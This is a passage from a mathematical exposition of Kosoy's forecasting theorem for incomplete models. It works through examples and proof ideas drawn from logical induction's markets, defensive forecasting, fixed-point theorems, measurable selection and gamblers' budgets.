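With $d = 0.001$, the probabilities differ by at most 0.0015 for an event about the next observation and by at most 0.0165 for one about the next five. For ten observations the bound is 0.51, and for eleven it exceeds 1 and is useless. Halving $d$ extends the useful range by roughly one observation. Since $d$ tends to zero by the theorem, the bound eventually becomes small for any fixed number of observations.

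Other choices of $\rho_n$ require accuracy over a longer horizon. If each later observation counted 1% less than the one before, instead of 50% less, the weight would take about 70 observations to halve. The horizon can also grow with time. For example, $\rho_n$ could put two sequences a distance 1 apart if they differ anywhere in the next $n$ observations, and start halving only after that. The probabilities of any event about the next $n$ observations would then differ by at most $1.5d$, so the period of reliable forecasts would grow without limit.

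Theorem 1 holds for any sequence of distances $\rho_n$ compatible with the topology of the observation space, but the forecaster depends on which sequence is chosen. Kosoy explains informally that this choice determines how far into the future the forecast has to be right. The user must choose the distances in advance, along with the list of models and their regular upper bounds.

### The copied bits

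Now put the copying rule on the list as an incomplete model. Every member of the updated set gives probability 1 to copying in each later pair. Suppose that $n$ pairs are complete and that the forecast is a distance $d$ from the set. Copying in the next pair is an event about the next two bits, so the forecast gives it a probability of at least $1 - 2.5d$. For the pair after that the bound is $1 - 8.5d$, and in general, for the pair that comes $k$ pairs after the next one, it is

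$$1 - \left(\tfrac12 + 2^{2k+1}\right)d.$$

For any fixed $k$, this tends to 1 as $d$ goes to zero. The same holds for a forecast made in the middle of a pair, after the forecaster has seen the first bit but not its copy. By contrast, the Bayesian mixture of two complete models stayed at 2/3 forever.

There are no exceptional sequences in this case. For any sequence that obeys the copying rule, however complicated its first bits are, the model contains the distribution that gives that sequence probability 1. A result that holds for almost every sequence under this distribution must hold for that sequence. The forecaster therefore learns the rule on every sequence that obeys it, including the one produced by an opponent who picks each first bit to contradict the forecast.

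But the guarantee applies to one pair at a time. Suppose that after $n$ observations a forecaster assigns each future pair a probability $1/n$ of breaking the rule, independently of the others. As $n$ grows, its probability of copying in any particular pair tends to 1, and its distance from the model tends to 0. Yet for every $n$ it gives probability zero to the claim that all future pairs will obey the rule, because infinitely many independent chances of failure, each with probability $1/n$, make at least one failure certain.

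### Why convergence in total variation is stronger

A Bayesian forecaster whose list contains the true environment does better than this. By the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, its forecasts converge in total variation, which covers even events that depend on infinitely many observations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If the hypothesis is true, the Bayesian's probability for it tends to 1, even though the Bayesian has seen only finitely many ravens at any time.

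The difference shows up even with a coin. Let the true environment be a fair coin, and suppose that after $n$ tosses the forecaster expects independent tosses with a probability of heads equal to $1/2 + 1/n$. To turn the truth into the forecast, we can switch some tails to heads, so that a switch happens at each toss with probability $1/n$. A first switch at the next toss moves a sequence a distance 1, a first switch at the one after moves it 1/2, and so on. The total cost is at most

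$$\frac1n\left(1+\frac12+\frac14+\dots\right)=\frac2n,$$

so the rescaled Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance is at most $2/n$ and tends to zero.

The total variation distance over the infinite future, however, is 1 at every $n$. Consider the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 1/2. By the law of large numbers, it has probability 1 for the fair coin and probability 0 under the forecast. At $n = 100$, where the forecast for each toss is 0.51 and the rescaled distance is at most 0.02, the largest disagreement depends on how many tosses the event may involve:

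| Future tosses considered | Largest difference in probability (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 0.998 |
| All | 1 |

It takes on the order of $n^2$ tosses to tell the forecast from the truth, so the forecast stays reliable for longer as $n$ grows, but it always becomes unreliable eventually. If the distance $\rho_n$ gave full weight to the next $n^3$ tosses, it would include this error, and this forecaster would fail to converge.

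Ordinary Bayesian learners can end up in the same position. In *Learning the ergodic decomposition*, Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014) consider an agent who starts with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads. The agent eventually predicts the next tosses as well as someone who knew the true value $\theta$, but always gives probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency is $\theta$. No prior fixes this for every coin, because no single distribution converges in total variation to every possible coin. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition in the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, which concerns events of probability zero, is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

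The agent does achieve a kind of learning called weak merging, which requires the total variation distance over the next $k$ observations to tend to zero for each fixed $k$. For a complete model of a sequence of bits, weak merging is equivalent to convergence in the halving distance. Convergence in the halving distance implies weak merging by the bound on events about the next $k$ bits. The converse holds because, if two forecasts nearly agree about the next $k$ bits, their later disagreements add at most $2^{-k}$ to the distance between them.

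How much is lost depends on what the forecast is for. Al-Najjar and Shmaya argue that decision makers who discount the future, or care only about a fixed number of periods, don't need convergence in total variation. In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, Vovk (2007) considers only forecasts one step ahead. He finds the infinite horizon much less natural in his setting, which makes no assumptions about the probabilities of anything outside the forecasting game. Kosoy's guarantee covers any horizon fixed in advance, but it doesn't justify confidence that a law will hold forever.

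### Predictors that sleep through some rounds

When only the next observation matters, sleeping experts offer a simpler way to learn the copying rule. Freund, Schapire and colleagues studied these experts, which they called specialists, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997), building on a framework that Avrim Blum had proposed. One motive was sorting news articles by topic, where each specialist could be tied to a word and make predictions only for articles containing it.

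Their version of Bayes' rule averages the predictions of the specialists that are awake, then updates their weights while keeping their combined weight the same. It leaves the sleeping specialists' weights unchanged. For any specialist with starting weight $p$, the algorithm's total loss over the rounds in which that specialist was awake exceeds the specialist's own loss by at most $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. This holds even if an adversary chooses which specialists are awake, their predictions and the outcomes.

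This repairs the two-hypothesis example. Hypothesis B stays, predicting a 1 for the first bit of each pair and a fair coin for the second. Hypothesis A is replaced with a specialist that sleeps on the first bits and predicts with certainty that each second bit copies the first. Both start with weight 1/2, and the sequence is all ones. Only B is awake on the first bit, so its correct prediction doesn't reduce the specialist's weight. On the second bit, the combined forecast for a 1 is 3/4, and the specialist's weight then rises to 2/3. The ratio of its weight to B's doubles with every pair, so the later forecasts for the second bit are 5/6, 9/10 and so on, reaching 0.9995 after ten completed pairs.

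According to Kosoy, the sleeping-experts setting covers next-observation forecasting for every rule that fixes the full distribution of the next observation at certain times and leaves other times open, at least if all observations come from the same finite set. For these problems, it also has the advantage of an explicit loss bound, while Theorem 1 gives only a limit. It does not forecast the whole sequence, so it does not give, for example, the probability of copying several pairs from now.

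Even for the next observation, the theorem covers rules that no schedule of waking and sleeping can express. One is the earlier rule that every number in a sequence of numbers from 0 to 3 is odd. A specialist for this rule would be awake in every round and would have to divide the probability between 1 and 3. Suppose it gives each of them 1/2, a rival gives 0.6 to 3 and 0.4 to 2, and every observation is 3. The rival gains a factor of 1.2 in each round, and after 50 rounds the odds are about 9,100 to 1 in its favour. The combined forecast therefore gives an even number a probability of nearly 0.4, although none has occurred. If the rule is on Kosoy's list as an incomplete model, the forecaster's probability of an even number tends to zero, and the rule doesn't have to specify how often 3 comes up.

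## From logical induction's traders to gamblers

The proof of Theorem 1 treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. The idea comes from *Logical Induction* (2016), in which Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI used a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Such statements aren't random, but someone can be unsure whether one is true and become surer by thinking for longer. For example, someone who hasn't counted the ones in a sum of several thousand ones may be unsure whether the sum is even or odd.

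### A market in mathematical statements

The market trades shares in sentences of formal logic. A share is worth one dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. The market lists new prices every day, and anyone may buy or sell at them. A deductive process slowly adds to the list of proven sentences, much as a database of checked proofs grows when mathematicians submit new ones.

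A trader is a rule that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day, given the prices. It is efficiently computable if working out its strategy for day $n$ takes at most polynomial time in $n$.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has paid $4.50$ dollars for nine shares, which without a proof could be worth nine dollars or nothing. From day 10 each share is known to be worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. Its gains grow without limit, although it never risked more than $4.50$ dollars.

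*Logical Induction* calls this exploitation. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on a given day if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proven by that day. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

The definition considers all plausible worlds because some sentences are never proved or disproved. Suppose "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is provable, but neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ is. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for five dollars in total. Once the proof of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" appears, the shares are worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world. The trader is then at least five dollars ahead, although nobody will ever learn which shares pay.

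A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) paraphrases this to mean that traders with "finite risk tolerance" must not be able to earn unbounded profits.

Such a market has to learn patterns, because a trader could profit from any efficiently recognizable pattern that the prices didn't reflect. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For large $n$, a logical inductor will by day $n$ give a probability near 1 to the claim that the $n$th output is one of these three numbers, however long the program takes to run. It can learn this without predicting which of the three it will be. In the same way, Kosoy's forecaster can learn that every number in a sequence is odd.

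### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* has three parts, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

**MarketMaker** receives a single trader's strategy for the day, then sets prices against it. Suppose a rule raises the price of each sentence the trader would buy at the current prices and lowers the price of each sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between zero and one dollar. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that already cost a dollar and sells only those that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world.

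The theorem requires the trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could make money at every price on a sentence that states that its own price is below 50 cents. It would buy when the price is below 50 cents, which makes the sentence true, and sell when the price is 50 cents or more, which makes it false. A continuous trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling, so there is a price at which it does neither. Given a series of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices for them converge to 50 cents.

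MarketMaker only has to find these prices approximately. It searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whichever world is actual. The trader's gains over all days then total at most one dollar.

**Budgeter** limits a trader's losses by shrinking its orders. Suppose the budget is ten dollars and the trader is already six dollars down in some plausible world. If its next order could lose another eight dollars in that world, Budgeter cuts the order by at least half. If the trader's losses would never have reached the budget, Budgeter leaves its orders unchanged. An exploiting trader has bounded losses, so a large enough budget doesn't change its trades.

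**TradingFirm** combines all efficiently computable traders, under every whole-dollar budget, into one trader. No program can pick out exactly the efficient programs, so TradingFirm lists every program with every polynomial time limit and counts a program's trade as zero whenever it exceeds its limit. Traders further down the list get smaller weights, which keeps the firm's total possible loss finite. If any trader on the list exploited the market, its unlimited gains would outweigh the other traders' losses, and the firm would exploit the market too. But MarketMaker sets prices so that the firm gains at most one dollar, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

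### What changes in Kosoy's version

Kosoy keeps this plan, using a fixed-point argument, budgets and pooling, but replaces logic with the forecasting of observations:

| *Logical Induction* | Kosoy's paper |
|---|---|
| Market | Forecaster |
| Trader | Gambler |
| Sentences | Observation sequences |
| Deductive process | Random observations |
| Worlds consistent with the proofs so far | Sequences that begin with the observations so far |
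| Finite list of prices | Probability distribution over infinite sequences |
| All efficiently computable traders | Any countable collection of gamblers |

On any given day, a logical inductor's prices may contradict each other. In one example from *Logical Induction*, "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents and "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents. Buying both costs 95 cents, and exactly one pays a dollar. The prices become a consistent probability distribution only in the limit. Kosoy's forecasts are probability distributions from the first step, so they never contain such contradictions. Expected values also follow directly from these distributions, whereas *Logical Induction* has to construct them from the prices of sentences.

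Kosoy proves that a suitable forecaster exists but gives no algorithm for computing its forecasts. *Logical Induction*, by contrast, describes a program that will eventually print the prices for any given day, even if the search takes extremely long. Kosoy's forecasts may have no finite description, and her gamblers may be rules that no computer could carry out.

### Bets and their payoffs

A bet is a continuous function $\beta(\mu, x)$ of the forecast $\mu$ and the observation sequence $x$. For a given forecast it works like a contract that pays $\beta(\mu,x)$ if the sequence turns out to be $x$. The gambler buys this contract at its expected value under the forecast, so the payoff is

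$$V\beta(\mu,x) = \beta(\mu,x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu}\big[\beta(\mu,x')\big].$$

If we average this over sequences drawn from $\mu$, the two terms cancel. Every bet is therefore fair according to the forecast, and a gambler can expect to profit only if the forecast is wrong.

For a single bit, the forecast is just the probability $p$ of a 1. Suppose the contract pays $u$ if the bit is 1 and $v$ if it is 0, where both numbers may depend on $p$. The contract costs $pu + (1-p)v$. Subtracting this from $u$ leaves $(1-p)(u-v)$, and subtracting it from $v$ leaves $-p(u-v)$. If $y$ is the bit and $S(p) = u - v$, both cases fit one formula:

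$$\text{payoff} = S(p)\,(y-p).$$

So every bet on a bit amounts to buying $S(p)$ shares in the bit being 1, at a price of $p$ each. If $S(p)$ is negative, the gambler sells shares instead.

Suppose a gambler thinks that the probability of a 1 is 0.7 and buys $S(p) = 10(0.7-p)$ shares:

| Forecast $p$ | Shares bought | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Average payoff if the true probability is 0.7 |
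|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Each bet has an average payoff of zero under the forecast in its row. If the gambler is right about the 0.7, its average gain against a forecast of $p$ is $10(0.7-p)^2$, so it profits on average from every forecast except 0.7.

A gambler chooses a bet like this at every step, after seeing the observations and all earlier forecasts. The bet specifies how many shares to buy at every possible new forecast, so the forecaster can take all these responses into account when it picks one. Bets must vary continuously with the new forecast, but they can depend much less regularly on earlier forecasts, because those are already fixed when the forecaster picks the new one.

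### When a forecaster dominates a gambler

Bets can concern observations far in the future, so at any time a gambler may have many unsettled bets. Its total winnings then depend on how the sequence continues. Kosoy therefore keeps track of two numbers. Just after the gambler places its $n$th bet, let $W_n^{\min}(x)$ be the lowest total that its first $n$ bets could still pay, over all sequences that share the observations made so far with $x$. Let $W_n^{\max}(x)$ be the highest. The forecaster dominates the gambler if, for every observation sequence $x$,

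$$\inf_n W_n^{\min}(x) > -\infty \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sup_n W_n^{\max}(x) < +\infty.$$

In words, a gambler whose possible losses stay bounded must have bounded possible winnings too.

Because we consider every possible future, a profit counts as soon as it is certain. Suppose today's forecast gives the hundredth bit a 0.3 probability of being 1, and a gambler buys one share at that price. Its total could end up anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7. Tomorrow the forecast rises to 0.6 and the gambler sells the share. Its lowest and highest possible totals are now both 0.3, long before the bit arrives. If the forecaster kept revising its forecasts this way for one distant bit after another, the gambler could make a riskless profit each time, and the forecaster would not dominate it.

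The condition on losses is needed because a gambler with unlimited credit can beat even a perfect forecaster. Suppose the observations are tosses of a fair coin and every forecast gives heads a probability of 1/2. A gambler stakes one dollar on heads at even odds, doubles its stake after every loss, and returns to one dollar after every win. Each head leaves it one dollar richer than the one before, so its winnings grow without limit. But the coin also produces ever longer runs of tails. After ten in a row, the gambler has lost 1,023 dollars since the last head and is staking another 1,024. With probability 1 its possible losses are unbounded, so the definition places no limit on its winnings.

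Even so, this forecaster does not dominate the doubling gambler. If heads and tails alternate forever, the gambler never loses twice in a row, so its possible losses stay bounded while its winnings grow without limit. A fair coin has probability zero of producing that sequence, but the definition covers every sequence and does not refer to a true distribution.

Now suppose the forecaster is certain of heads before every toss, and the gambler still buys as many shares in heads as it otherwise would have. Each share costs a full dollar, so the gambler can never make a profit, and the forecaster dominates it even though the forecasts are terrible. Kosoy generalizes this example to any rule that names the next observation. A forecaster that is always certain of the named observation dominates a gambler that always bets on it, even if the rule is wrong every time.

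Domination therefore implies little about accuracy unless the collection contains gamblers that would profit from bad forecasts. Kosoy's theorem about domination, the counterpart of the main theorem in *Logical Induction*, shows that for any countable collection of gamblers, some forecaster dominates them all. To prove Theorem 1 from this, she gives each incomplete model its own gamblers. The true environment first matters here, because whether these gamblers make money depends on whether their model is true.

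### The forum posts of 2017

Kosoy developed this framework in a series of forum posts before she wrote the paper. In *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017), posted on 18 January, she replaced worlds with the points of an abstract space. A point could be a consistent assignment of truth values to all sentences, as in logical induction, but also a sequence of bits or real numbers. Prices became probability distributions on the space. The deductive process became a shrinking sequence of closed sets, each containing the points still possible.

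The post already contained the idea of domination and a proof that one market can dominate every trader in a countable family. Kosoy ignored computation because her questions were about what can be learned from information alone, and she thought numerical approximations would only obscure the answers.

In that version the shrinking sets were fixed in advance, so there was only one course of events to consider. Kosoy next let the observations be random, drawn from a true environment. A market then had to give a distribution for every possible history, and domination became a condition on every possible sequence. The existence proof became harder because the forecasts also had to depend measurably on the history. Finally, she designed traders for incomplete models in *Learning incomplete models using dominant markets*.

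The markets and traders of these posts became forecasters and gamblers in the paper. MIRI presented the result as evidence that the methods of logical induction are also useful in classical sequence prediction, which does not involve logic.

### Defensive forecasting

Kosoy also credits an older line of work with similar ideas. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) studies the problem one bit at a time, as a game between three players. In each round Skeptic announces a continuous function $S$, Forecaster announces a probability $p$, and Reality reveals the bit $y$. Skeptic's capital then changes by $S(p)(y-p)$, which is the payoff formula for a bet on a single bit.

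They proved that Forecaster can always prevent this capital from growing, and the proof takes three lines:

- If $S(p) = 0$ for some $p$, forecast that $p$. Skeptic then buys nothing.
- If $S$ is always positive, forecast 1. Skeptic buys shares at the full price of 1 and can't profit.
- If $S$ is always negative, forecast 0. Skeptic sells shares for nothing and can't profit.

A continuous function that is never zero can't change sign, so these cases cover every possibility. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the bits to defeat the forecasts.

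The statistician Philip Dawid had constructed such an opponent, which produces a 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and a 0 otherwise. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the bits with forecasts near 0.3 are 1s, and likewise for other forecasts. No forecaster can be well calibrated against Dawid's opponent if the test may treat 0.499 and 0.5 as entirely different forecasts. A continuous test can't separate them so sharply. Vovk and colleagues point out that forecasts designed to pass a rich enough collection of continuous tests approach 0.5 against this opponent. A logical inductor prices the sentences about their own prices in the same way.

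As with domination, the quality of the forecasts depends on the bets. If Skeptic only bets that 1s will be more frequent than forecast, Forecaster can forecast $p = 1$ in every round. If Skeptic tests for errors in both directions but its stakes don't depend on $p$, Forecaster can still forecast only 0 or 1 without letting Skeptic profit, and this keeps the running total of the errors $y - p$ between −1 and 1. To get useful probabilities, Vovk and colleagues combined many strategies that each bet only when the forecast is close to a particular value.

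The resulting forecaster is easy to run, because a computer can find a zero of $S$ by repeatedly halving an interval. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which stays close to the frequency of ones so far. When Vovk and colleagues then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones, the forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. They rose again during the ones, but paused near 0.5.

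Kosoy notes that each forecast in *Defensive Forecasting* is a single probability for the next bit, whereas each of hers is a distribution over infinite sequences of much more general observations. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues had already covered forecasts with more than two possible outcomes in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Akimichi Takemura with a 2004 version that allows outcomes in any compact metric space, such as the space of infinite sequences of bits.

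In Takemura's game, however, Reality reveals the whole outcome at the end of each round, so every bet is settled before the next round begins. Kosoy's forecaster sees only one more observation of the same infinite sequence at each step. Old bets can remain open while gamblers place new ones, and every forecast has to be consistent with the observations already made.

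## Setting forecasts so that the gamblers cannot profit

A bet specifies the gambler's order at every possible forecast, so the forecaster can choose its forecast based on the bet. Kosoy proves that for any single bet, there is a forecast at which the gambler can't make a profit, whatever happens next. She then combines countably many gamblers into one, so the forecaster faces only one bet at a time.

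### A forecast that makes a bet unwinnable

A bet $\beta(\mu,x)$ costs its expected value under the forecast $\mu$, so the gambler profits on the sequences $x$ where the bet pays more than that. If the forecast puts all its probability on the sequences where the bet pays most, the expected value equals the maximum payoff, and the gambler cannot profit on any sequence.

**Lemma A.1.** For every continuous bet $\beta$, there is a forecast $\mu$ that gives probability 1 to the set of sequences $x$ at which $\beta(\mu,x)$ is largest.

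At this forecast, the payoff on every sequence $x$ is

$$V\beta(\mu,x) = \beta(\mu,x) - \max_{x'}\beta(\mu,x') \le 0.$$

Setting the forecast is difficult because the contract depends on it. If we move the probability to the sequences that pay most, the gambler orders a different contract, and other sequences may then pay most.

For example, suppose the next observation is 0, 1 or 2, with forecast probabilities $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. A gambler bets on the assumptions that 0 has a probability of at least 0.7 and that 1 has a probability of at least 0.6. These can't both be right. It buys $0.7-p_0$ shares in 0 if $p_0$ is below 0.7, and $0.6-p_1$ shares in 1 if $p_1$ is below 0.6. If the forecast is 1/3 for each outcome, the contract pays most on 0. But if we move all the probability to 0, the gambler stops buying 0 and the contract pays most on 1. If we then move all the probability to 1,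 the contract pays most on 0 again.

The forecast that works gives outcome 0 a probability of 0.55, outcome 1 a probability of 0.45 and outcome 2 a probability of zero. The gambler then buys 0.15 shares in each of the first two outcomes. These shares cost 0.15 in total and pay 0.15 if either outcome happens, so the gambler breaks even. If outcome 2 happens, the gambler loses the 0.15.

### The fixed-point theorem

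For any forecast $\mu$, let $K(\mu)$ be the set of forecasts that put all their probability on the sequences $x$ where $\beta(\mu,x)$ is largest. The lemma requires a fixed point of $K$, which is a forecast $\mu$ such that $\mu \in K(\mu)$.

For a single bit, where the gambler buys $S(p)$ shares in a 1 at price $p$, $K(p)$ contains only the forecast 1 if $S(p)$ is positive and only the forecast 0 if $S(p)$ is negative. If $S(p)$ is zero, both outcomes pay the gambler the same, and $K(p)$ contains every forecast from 0 to 1. A fixed point is therefore a price at which the gambler doesn't trade, a price of 1 at which it buys, or a price of 0 at which it sells. These are the three cases in the proof by Vovk and colleagues.

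Brouwer's theorem, which *Logical Induction* uses to set prices, isn't enough here. It applies to functions that return a single point in a space with finitely many dimensions. $K$ returns a set, because several sequences may tie for the highest payout, and a distribution over infinite sequences has infinitely many dimensions. Kosoy uses the Kakutani-Glicksberg-Fan theorem, which extends Brouwer's result in both respects. It guarantees a fixed point if the space of forecasts is convex and compact (so that every series of forecasts has a subseries that converges to a forecast) and if $K$ meets three conditions:

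- **Every set $K(\mu)$ is non-empty.** A continuous contract on a compact space reaches its maximum somewhere, and a forecast can put all its probability there.
- **Every set $K(\mu)$ is convex.** A mixture of two forecasts that put all their probability on the best-paying sequences does so too.
- **The graph of $K$ is closed.** Suppose that forecasts $\mu_i$ approach $\mu$, and that forecasts $\nu_i$ taken from $K(\mu_i)$ approach $\nu$. For each $i$, the expected payout of the contract $\beta(\mu_i,\cdot)$ under $\nu_i$ equals its largest payout. Because the bet is continuous, both sides of this equation converge, so the expected payout of $\beta(\mu,\cdot)$ under $\nu$ is also its largest payout. This puts $\nu$ in $K(\mu)$.

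Kosoy assumes that the observations at each step come from a compact space, such as a finite set or a closed interval of temperatures. Without this restriction, each observation could be any whole number, and a contract might pay as many units as the next number. Whatever finite average the forecast gave, the next number could be more than one unit above it, so the gambler could gain at least one unit in every round.

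There are other proofs of the same result. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) considers, for each outcome, the set of forecasts at which the gambler doesn't profit if that outcome occurs. These sets are closed, so by compactness they all share a forecast if every finite group of them does. This reduces the problem to finitely many outcomes. *Predictions as statements and decisions* uses Ky Fan's minimax theorem instead, and describes the result as the game-theoretic counterpart of a lemma by Levin, which shows that for any test of randomness there are forecasts that are ideal by that test.

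### Why bets must be continuous

Consider a rule that buys one share in a 1 if the price is below 1/2, and otherwise sells one share. Let it play against Dawid's opponent, which produces a 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and a 0 otherwise. The rule gains $1-p$ if the price $p$ is below 1/2 and $p$ otherwise, so it gains at least 1/2 every round. After 100 rounds it is at least 50 units ahead.

No forecaster dominates this rule, so the theorem would be false if such rules counted as gamblers. The proof fails for this rule because the graph of $K$ is not closed. For prices just below 1/2, $K(p)$ contains only the forecast 1, so a closed graph would require $K(1/2)$ to contain 1. But the rule sells at exactly 1/2, so $K(1/2)$ contains only 0.

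Now smooth the switch. Between prices of 0.49 and 0.51, let the order change steadily from buying one share to selling one:

$$S(p) = \frac{0.5-p}{0.01}.$$

Outside this narrow band, the gambler behaves as before. At a price of 1/2 it buys nothing, so it cannot profit whatever the opponent does. A small error in the price lets it gain only a little. At 0.4999, for example, it buys 0.01 shares and can gain about 0.005.

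The safe price can differ from 1/2. In an example from *Logical Induction*, a friend who can read your beliefs with a brain scanner asks how likely it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. A probability of 80% or more at that time would make the claim false, and a lower one would make it true. Your probability should therefore settle near 80%. A logical inductor's prices for a series of such claims come so close to 80% that efficient traders can't tell whether the next price will be above or below it.

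A forecaster that tossed coins could handle even the sharp switch if the opponent had to choose each bit before the toss. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability. The rule buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one, so it gains 0.501 half the time and loses 0.499 half the time, whichever bit the opponent chose. Its average gain drops from at least 1/2 to 0.001. Vovk and colleagues think that randomization is probably necessary to pass tests with sharp switches, and note that very little is enough. Kosoy's forecaster doesn't toss coins, and the opponent may know the forecast before acting, so her theorem needs continuous bets.

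Allowing only continuous betting strategies may not exclude much, since Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory corresponds to one.

### Making the forecast depend on the history

So far we have looked at one bet in isolation. In the full problem, the forecaster has already seen a history $y$, and its forecast must give probability 1 to the sequences that begin with $y$. Kosoy applies the lemma only to the continuations of $y$, which gives a safe forecast for each history and each bet.

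There are often many safe forecasts. For example, if a gambler sells shares in a 1 only at prices above 0.4, every price from 0 to 0.4 is safe. The forecaster has to choose one for each history. Like the choice of bets for an incomplete model, this choice must be measurable, because the proof of Theorem 1 averages the gamblers' winnings over random histories.

If the observations come from finite sets, there are finitely many histories of each length, and any choice of safe forecasts will do. If the observations are continuous, there may be no choice of safe forecasts that varies continuously with them. Suppose a thermometer shows $t$ degrees, and a gambler then buys $t-20$ shares that pay out if the next observation is 1, whatever the price. The only safe forecast is 1 if $t$ is above 20 and 0 if $t$ is below 20, so the forecast has to jump at 20 degrees. A rule with a single jump is still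 measurable.

The Kuratowski-Ryll-Nardzewski selection theorem gives conditions under which a measurable choice exists. The set of safe forecasts must be closed and non-empty for every history and bet. And for any open set of forecasts, the histories and bets that have a safe forecast in that set must themselves form a measurable set. To check this, Kosoy shows that a forecast is safe exactly when two continuous quantities are zero:

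- the average distance between the actual history and the beginning of a sequence drawn from the forecast;
- the gap between the contract's largest payout on sequences with this history and its expected payout under the forecast.

The combinations of history, bet and safe forecast therefore form a closed set. Since the space of forecasts is compact, the second condition of the selection theorem follows.

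We can now build a forecaster against one gambler. At each step, the history and the earlier forecasts determine the gambler's next bet, and the selection rule then gives a forecast under which this bet cannot have a positive payoff. The gambler is therefore never ahead on any sequence, so the forecaster dominates it.

### A market with two gamblers

With several gamblers, the forecaster can add up their orders and treat the total as one bet. Take a single bit with price $p$ for a 1. Gambler A thinks that the price should be at least 0.7, so it buys $0.7-p$ shares when $p$ is below 0.7. Gambler B thinks that the price should be at most 0.4, so it sells $p-0.4$ shares when $p$ is above 0.4. A has weight 1 in the total and B has weight 1/2. The total order is zero when

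$$0.7-p = \tfrac12(p-0.4),$$

which gives $p = 0.6$. A then buys 0.1 shares, and B sells 0.2, which count as 0.1.

| | Order | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Payoff if the bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler A | buys 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Gambler B | sells 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| B at weight 1/2 | sells 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| A plus half of B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B has weight $w$, the price is $(0.7+0.4w)/(1+w)$, a weighted average of the two gamblers' limits. The price is 0.64 when $w = 1/4$ and 0.55 when $w = 1$.

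The gamblers can't profit in total, but that isn't enough for domination. Suppose that every bit is 0. Each gambler places the same order in every round, so the price stays at 0.6 and B gains 0.12 per round. A pays for this by losing 0.06 per round. B's winnings grow without limit while its losses stay bounded, so the forecaster doesn't dominate B. For the argument to work, A must eventually run out of money.

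### Budgets

Kosoy gives each gambler a budget $b$ and shrinks any bet that could exceed it. The calculation is slightly complicated because earlier bets may still be open. Let $W(x)$ be the gambler's total from its earlier bets if the observation sequence turns out to be $x$, and let $v(x)$ be the payoff of its new bet. The gambler can afford to lose $W(x)+b$ on the sequence $x$. The budget operator multiplies the new bet by

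$$N = \frac{1}{\max\left(1,\ \max_x \dfrac{-v(x)}{W(x)+b}\right)},$$

where $x$ ranges over all sequences that are still possible. If the bet is affordable on all of them, $N = 1$ and the bet stays as it was. If it could lose three times what the gambler can afford on some sequence, $N$ is at most 1/3.

The operator makes this comparison separately on each sequence, so bets can offset each other. Suppose the earlier gambler, which bought one share in the hundredth bit at a price of 0.3, has a budget of 1. If the bit is 0, it has 0.7 of its budget left. When the price rises to 0.6, suppose it wants to sell two shares instead of one. The sale would lose 0.8 if the bit is 1, but in that case the first share earns 0.7, so the gambler can afford to lose 1.7. The operator therefore leaves the sale unchanged, and the gambler's new total is −0.1 if the bit is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0.

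The operator leaves the original gambler's bets unchanged as long as its possible losses stay below $b$. The first time a bet could bring the total down to $-b$ or lower, the operator shrinks that bet if necessary, and the gambler places no more bets afterwards, even if this one wins. The budgeted gambler's total therefore never falls below $-b$. Its bets remain continuous in the new forecast, because the payoff $v(x)$ varies continuously with the forecast, while $W(x)+b$ is positive and doesn't depend on it.

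Now give gambler A in the two-gambler market a budget of 0.15, and let every bit be 0 again:

| Round | A's remaining budget | Price | Shares A buys | A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.516 | 0.058 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 or less | 0 | 0 |

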